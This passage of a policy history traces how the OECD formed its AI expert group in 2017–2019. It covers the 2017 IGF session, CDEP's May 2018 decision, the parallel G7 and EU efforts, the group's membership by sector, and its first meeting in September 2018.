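The OECD and MIC reused the conference's title for a 90-minute session at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, in Geneva on 20 December 2017. The session proposal, *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI* (Porciuncula and Yokomori, 2017), shows how closely the two organisations worked together. Lorrayne Porciuncula was at the OECD, and her co-proposer, Yuki Yokomori, was a MIC official on secondment there. The other organisers were Karine Perset and Nobuhisa Nishigata, the analysts who had presented the conference results to CDEP, and the proposal lists both as OECD staff.

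Nishigata may also have had a connection with MIC. When Masahiko Tominaga, the ministry's vice-minister, left early, the chair said that a colleague would answer questions for him. The live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017) give the colleague's name as "Mr. Norbert", possibly a mishearing of "Nobu", the name Nishigata used. Yokomori's secondment is certain, and through it Japan helped prepare the OECD's events, although there is no evidence that he influenced the OECD's conclusions.

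About 120 people attended, and Min, by then CDEP's chair, moderated. Tominaga presented MIC's nine principles. Perset then described the OECD's plans, in a talk that the captions wrongly attribute to Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft. The OECD would first review existing initiatives and look for ways to measure AI's effects. After that, she said, "we might work on high level principles", a non-binding framework that governments could use as a checklist when making policy. According to the organisers' report, which is only slightly firmer, the OECD "plans" to "consider" such principles.

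Her caution matched the committee's position. In November, CDEP's members had agreed only on the direction of future work, and a Recommendation would need a new decision. Others in Geneva were more willing to commit, and the organisers reported that participants agreed AI needed principles supported by governments, companies, civil society and researchers. In her talk, Nguyen asked for principles that engineers could put into practice, saying high-level ones would not be enough.

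An OECD spokesperson told Saez that the organisation planned an analytical report on AI for 2018, and that follow-up work might include guidelines on ethics and other policy questions (Saez, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*).

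## The decision of May 2018 and the forming of the group

CDEP met from 16 to 18 May 2018 and discussed the OECD's future work on AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The OECD says CDEP agreed that month to form an expert group "to scope principles to foster trust in and adoption ...", so the committee almost certainly made the decision at this meeting. It aimed to develop a draft Council Recommendation during 2019.

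Scoping the principles was a smaller task than drafting them. According to the Japanese translation of the OECD's background note, the experts were to narrow down the content of the principles. The OECD later called their product a "scoping proposal". The experts could suggest what the principles should cover and how to arrange them, but CDEP could reword their proposal or decide not to send the Council a Recommendation.

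The phrase "trust in and adoption of AI" combined a concern for safeguards with a wish for faster uptake, so governments with different priorities could support it. It rested on the idea that people take up a technology once they trust it, which the Council later wrote into the preamble of the Recommendation. That idea is plausible for products people choose for themselves, but less convincing in workplaces, where an employer can introduce a system whether or not the staff trust it.

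### The committee's debate

The committee's papers on the May debate do not appear to be public, so it is unclear who argued for the group or whether anyone opposed it. The November 2017 meeting, at which the Secretariat presented its plans after the Paris conference, is better documented. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) noted that eleven countries and the EU spoke in support. Britain and Canada asked whether the work should concentrate on transparency, trust and ethics, while the Netherlands wanted to add access to data and data sharing. Japan presented MIC's draft guidelines but said they were not a unified government position. It also said that a Recommendation must not regulate or bind developers in a way that discouraged them.

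The United States, France and South Korea are not among the twelve supporters named in the summary, but this does not mean they objected. All three later had members in the group.

The delegates also agreed that the new vote needed for a Recommendation would take place in November 2018 at the earliest, and that work towards the text would start in 2019 or later. By forming the expert group in May, the committee began preparing before that vote.

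The Recommendation seems to have remained an open question into the autumn. In their slides of 10 October 2018, Perset and Nishigata put a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI". The OECD's background note mentions an agreement to develop the draft but gives no date for it. CDEP may have held the second vote, or it may have treated the May decision as sufficient.

### The plan of 2016 and the outcome

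At the foresight forum in November 2016, Anne Carblanc had outlined a sequence of analysis, discussion and possible drafting. Each stage finished later than she had suggested, and the delays varied widely.

| Plan in November 2016 | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical work in 2017 | Full report, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published in June 2019 | About 18 months |
| Multistakeholder discussion in September 2017 | Paris conference on 26 and 27 October 2017 | About one month |
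| Guidance or a draft Recommendation during 2018, if members agreed | CDEP approved the final draft on 14–15 March 2019 | About two and a half months |

Whether the analysis was delayed depends on what counts as the analysis. Carblanc had promised analytical work rather than a book, and the OECD covered AI in its *Digital Economy Outlook* for 2017. But the full report was still "forthcoming" in October 2018, when the experts had already met once, so they started without the finished study they would have had under the original plan.

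The delay to the Recommendation is also open to interpretation. Carblanc had said only that the OECD "could consider" developing a text during 2018. By that standard the OECD was roughly on time, since it formed the group that year. The draft itself was delayed, but CDEP had accepted this in November 2017, when it postponed drafting until 2019. The expert group did not cause the delay, and it did much of its work in time the committee had already allowed.

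### Parallel efforts in 2018

The G7's innovation ministers had used the same phrase about trust and adoption seven weeks before CDEP's meeting, when they met in Montreal on 27 and 28 March under Canada's presidency. They named "increasing trust in and adoption of AI" as an aim alongside economic growth and inclusivity (G7, 2018). They also decided to encourage dialogue on AI among stakeholders, "supported by the OECD in its multistakeholder convener role". This went further than the single line about OECD support in the Turin declaration of 2017.

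The ministers did not ask the OECD to write principles or form a group, and there is no public evidence that CDEP acted at their request. Some influence is still likely, because every G7 country is a member of the OECD and the wording is close enough that coincidence is not the obvious explanation.

Canada also worked with France, which would take over the G7 presidency in 2019. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), dated 7 June, the two governments reaffirmed the Montreal statement and called for AI grounded in human rights, inclusion and diversity. They later planned an international panel on AI, separate from the OECD's group.

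OECD ministers discussed AI on 30 and 31 May, two weeks after CDEP's meeting. France, which chaired the ministers' meeting, reported in the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of MCM 2018* (2018) that members urged the organisation to pursue multistakeholder discussions on "the possible development of principles" for AI. The chair described the statement as having "a consensus minus one" without naming the dissenting country, and did not mention that CDEP had just agreed to form a group for this purpose. The OECD's 2019 chapter *AI policies and initiatives* describes the ministers' request as "in the same spirit" as CDEP's decision. This is the only explicit link between CDEP's decision and the other efforts, and the request came too late to have prompted the decision.

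The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018, almost six weeks after CDEP met. It had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and its task was to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy and investment. Nothing indicates that CDEP's delegates formed their group in response to the Commission's plans, although they could have known of them, because the Commission had announced its AI strategy in April.

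The two groups were in contact from the start. According to *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (European Commission, 2018), Karine Perset attended as an observer for the OECD. Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister, belonged to both groups. Irina Orssich, a Commission official in Brussels, attended the European meeting as staff and joined AIGO as a member. The Commission told its experts not to spend all their time on the question "What is AI?", whereas AIGO later gave that question to a subgroup.

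### Who joined the group

National delegations and the four stakeholder bodies nominated experts, and the Secretariat invited others. Wonki Min, who chaired CDEP, also chaired the group. There seems to be no public account of how he was chosen.

The OECD's list of participants contains 55 members. It covers the group's entire existence, since it includes thanks to the hosts of the January and February 2019 meetings. Some members may therefore have joined after September 2018. The balance of the membership differs depending on whether members are grouped by who put them forward or by where they worked.

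| Sector | Members by nomination | Members by employer |
|---|---:|---:|
| National governments | 31 | 25 |
| International and European bodies | 2 | 3 |
| Business | 4 | 9 |
| Trade unions | 2 | 2 |
| Civil society | 2 | 4 |
| Technical community | 1 | 1 |
| Universities and research institutes | – | 11 |
| Invited by the Secretariat | 13 | – |

The count by employer puts OpenAI under business, although the OECD described it at the time as a non-profit research company.

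Governments and the European Commission nominated 60 per cent of the members, but not all of these nominees were officials. Japan sent two professors, Susumu Hirano and Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the body that drafted MIC's guidelines. They were experienced advocates of Japan's 2016 proposal, although their presence alone does not show how much of it the other members accepted.

The national members came from 23 countries, all in the OECD except Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' member was Cyrus Hodes, who had spoken for The Future Society at the 2016 forum and by then advised the country's AI minister. None of the three was among the six non-OECD countries that signed up to the principles in May 2019, so taking part was evidently not required for signing and did not commit a country to it. Italy, Norway and Spain had supported the work in November 2017 but are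 not on the list of members.

The Secretariat invited 13 people, while the stakeholder bodies filled nine places, so OECD staff had more say than those bodies in who represented the world outside government. They brought in researchers from Harvard and MIT, the founder of the World Privacy Forum and an official from UNESCO. They also invited people from DeepMind, Element AI and other technology firms, which more than doubled the number of members who worked for companies.

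The group was thus "multistakeholder" in the sense that every sector had a seat, but the numbers were unequal. Unions had two members and companies had nine. Google was represented through BIAC, while DeepMind, which had the same parent company, had its own seat. USCIB, an American business association, later wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. However, USCIB had reason to advertise its members' influence, and most people with formal roles came from elsewhere. The chair and the four subgroup moderators all worked for governments, a regulator or research institutes.

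Published criticism of this balance is hard to find, and so is any reply from the OECD. The unions had the clearest grounds for complaint, but after the first meeting they criticised the wider debate about AI rather than their share of the seats. The best defence of the numbers is that the group could only make proposals, and that the stakeholder bodies could also take part in CDEP's work. This defence is weaker for people whom none of the four bodies represented. The OECD's rules for the later expert network limit each country and stakeholder body to two full members per group. Under those rules, BIAC would have lost two of its four full members, and South Korea and the United States would each have lost one of their three. The OECD does not present the limit as a response to complaints about AIGO.

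### The first meeting

The group first met at the OECD in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report by the union body TUAC for its members, said the experts were to contribute to the "scope and content" of the principles. These would cover democratic and social values, operating requirements for AI systems, and guidelines for government policy. Perset and Nishigata presented the same three-part outline two weeks later, with transparency and accountability among the general principles and access to data under policy. The experts therefore had a structure early on, although the examples in the slides were not yet agreed principles.

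TUAC also mentioned "a handful of invited experts", which would usually mean fewer than 13 people. Either the wording was loose or the Secretariat invited more experts after September. TUAC's representatives were Anna Byhovskaya, from its staff, and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions.

TUAC wanted humans to remain in command of AI systems and to have a right to an explanation. It also wanted developers to be required to test systems through simulation and validation, and it asked for audits to detect bias and security risks. It complained that many policy proposals on AI's social effects covered only education and training, and that some debates ignored collective bargaining and funds to help workers through the transition. Some of these demands went well beyond the voluntary approach that Japan had defended in CDEP. The experts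 would have to decide how much of each to include in their proposal.

Pam Dixon, the founder of the World Privacy Forum, attended the meeting as an invited expert. The forum's event notice, *OECD AI Expert Group; participant* (2018), called it "the first meeting of the group" and gave its purpose as discussing a framework of principles.

Sources disagree about when the group began. In its 2019 chapter, the OECD writes that CDEP "established" it in May 2018, in one place calling it the Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in Society. The Czech Academy of Sciences, on a web page about AI policy, dates the group's establishment to September. The dates differ because the OECD chapter counts from the committee's decision and the Czech Academy from the first meeting. The OECD is more precise in its background note, where it writes that CDEP agreed in May to form a group, which the organisation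 "subsequently established". The mandate therefore dates from May and the experts' work from September. The OECD does not say when, between those dates, delegations and staff chose the members.
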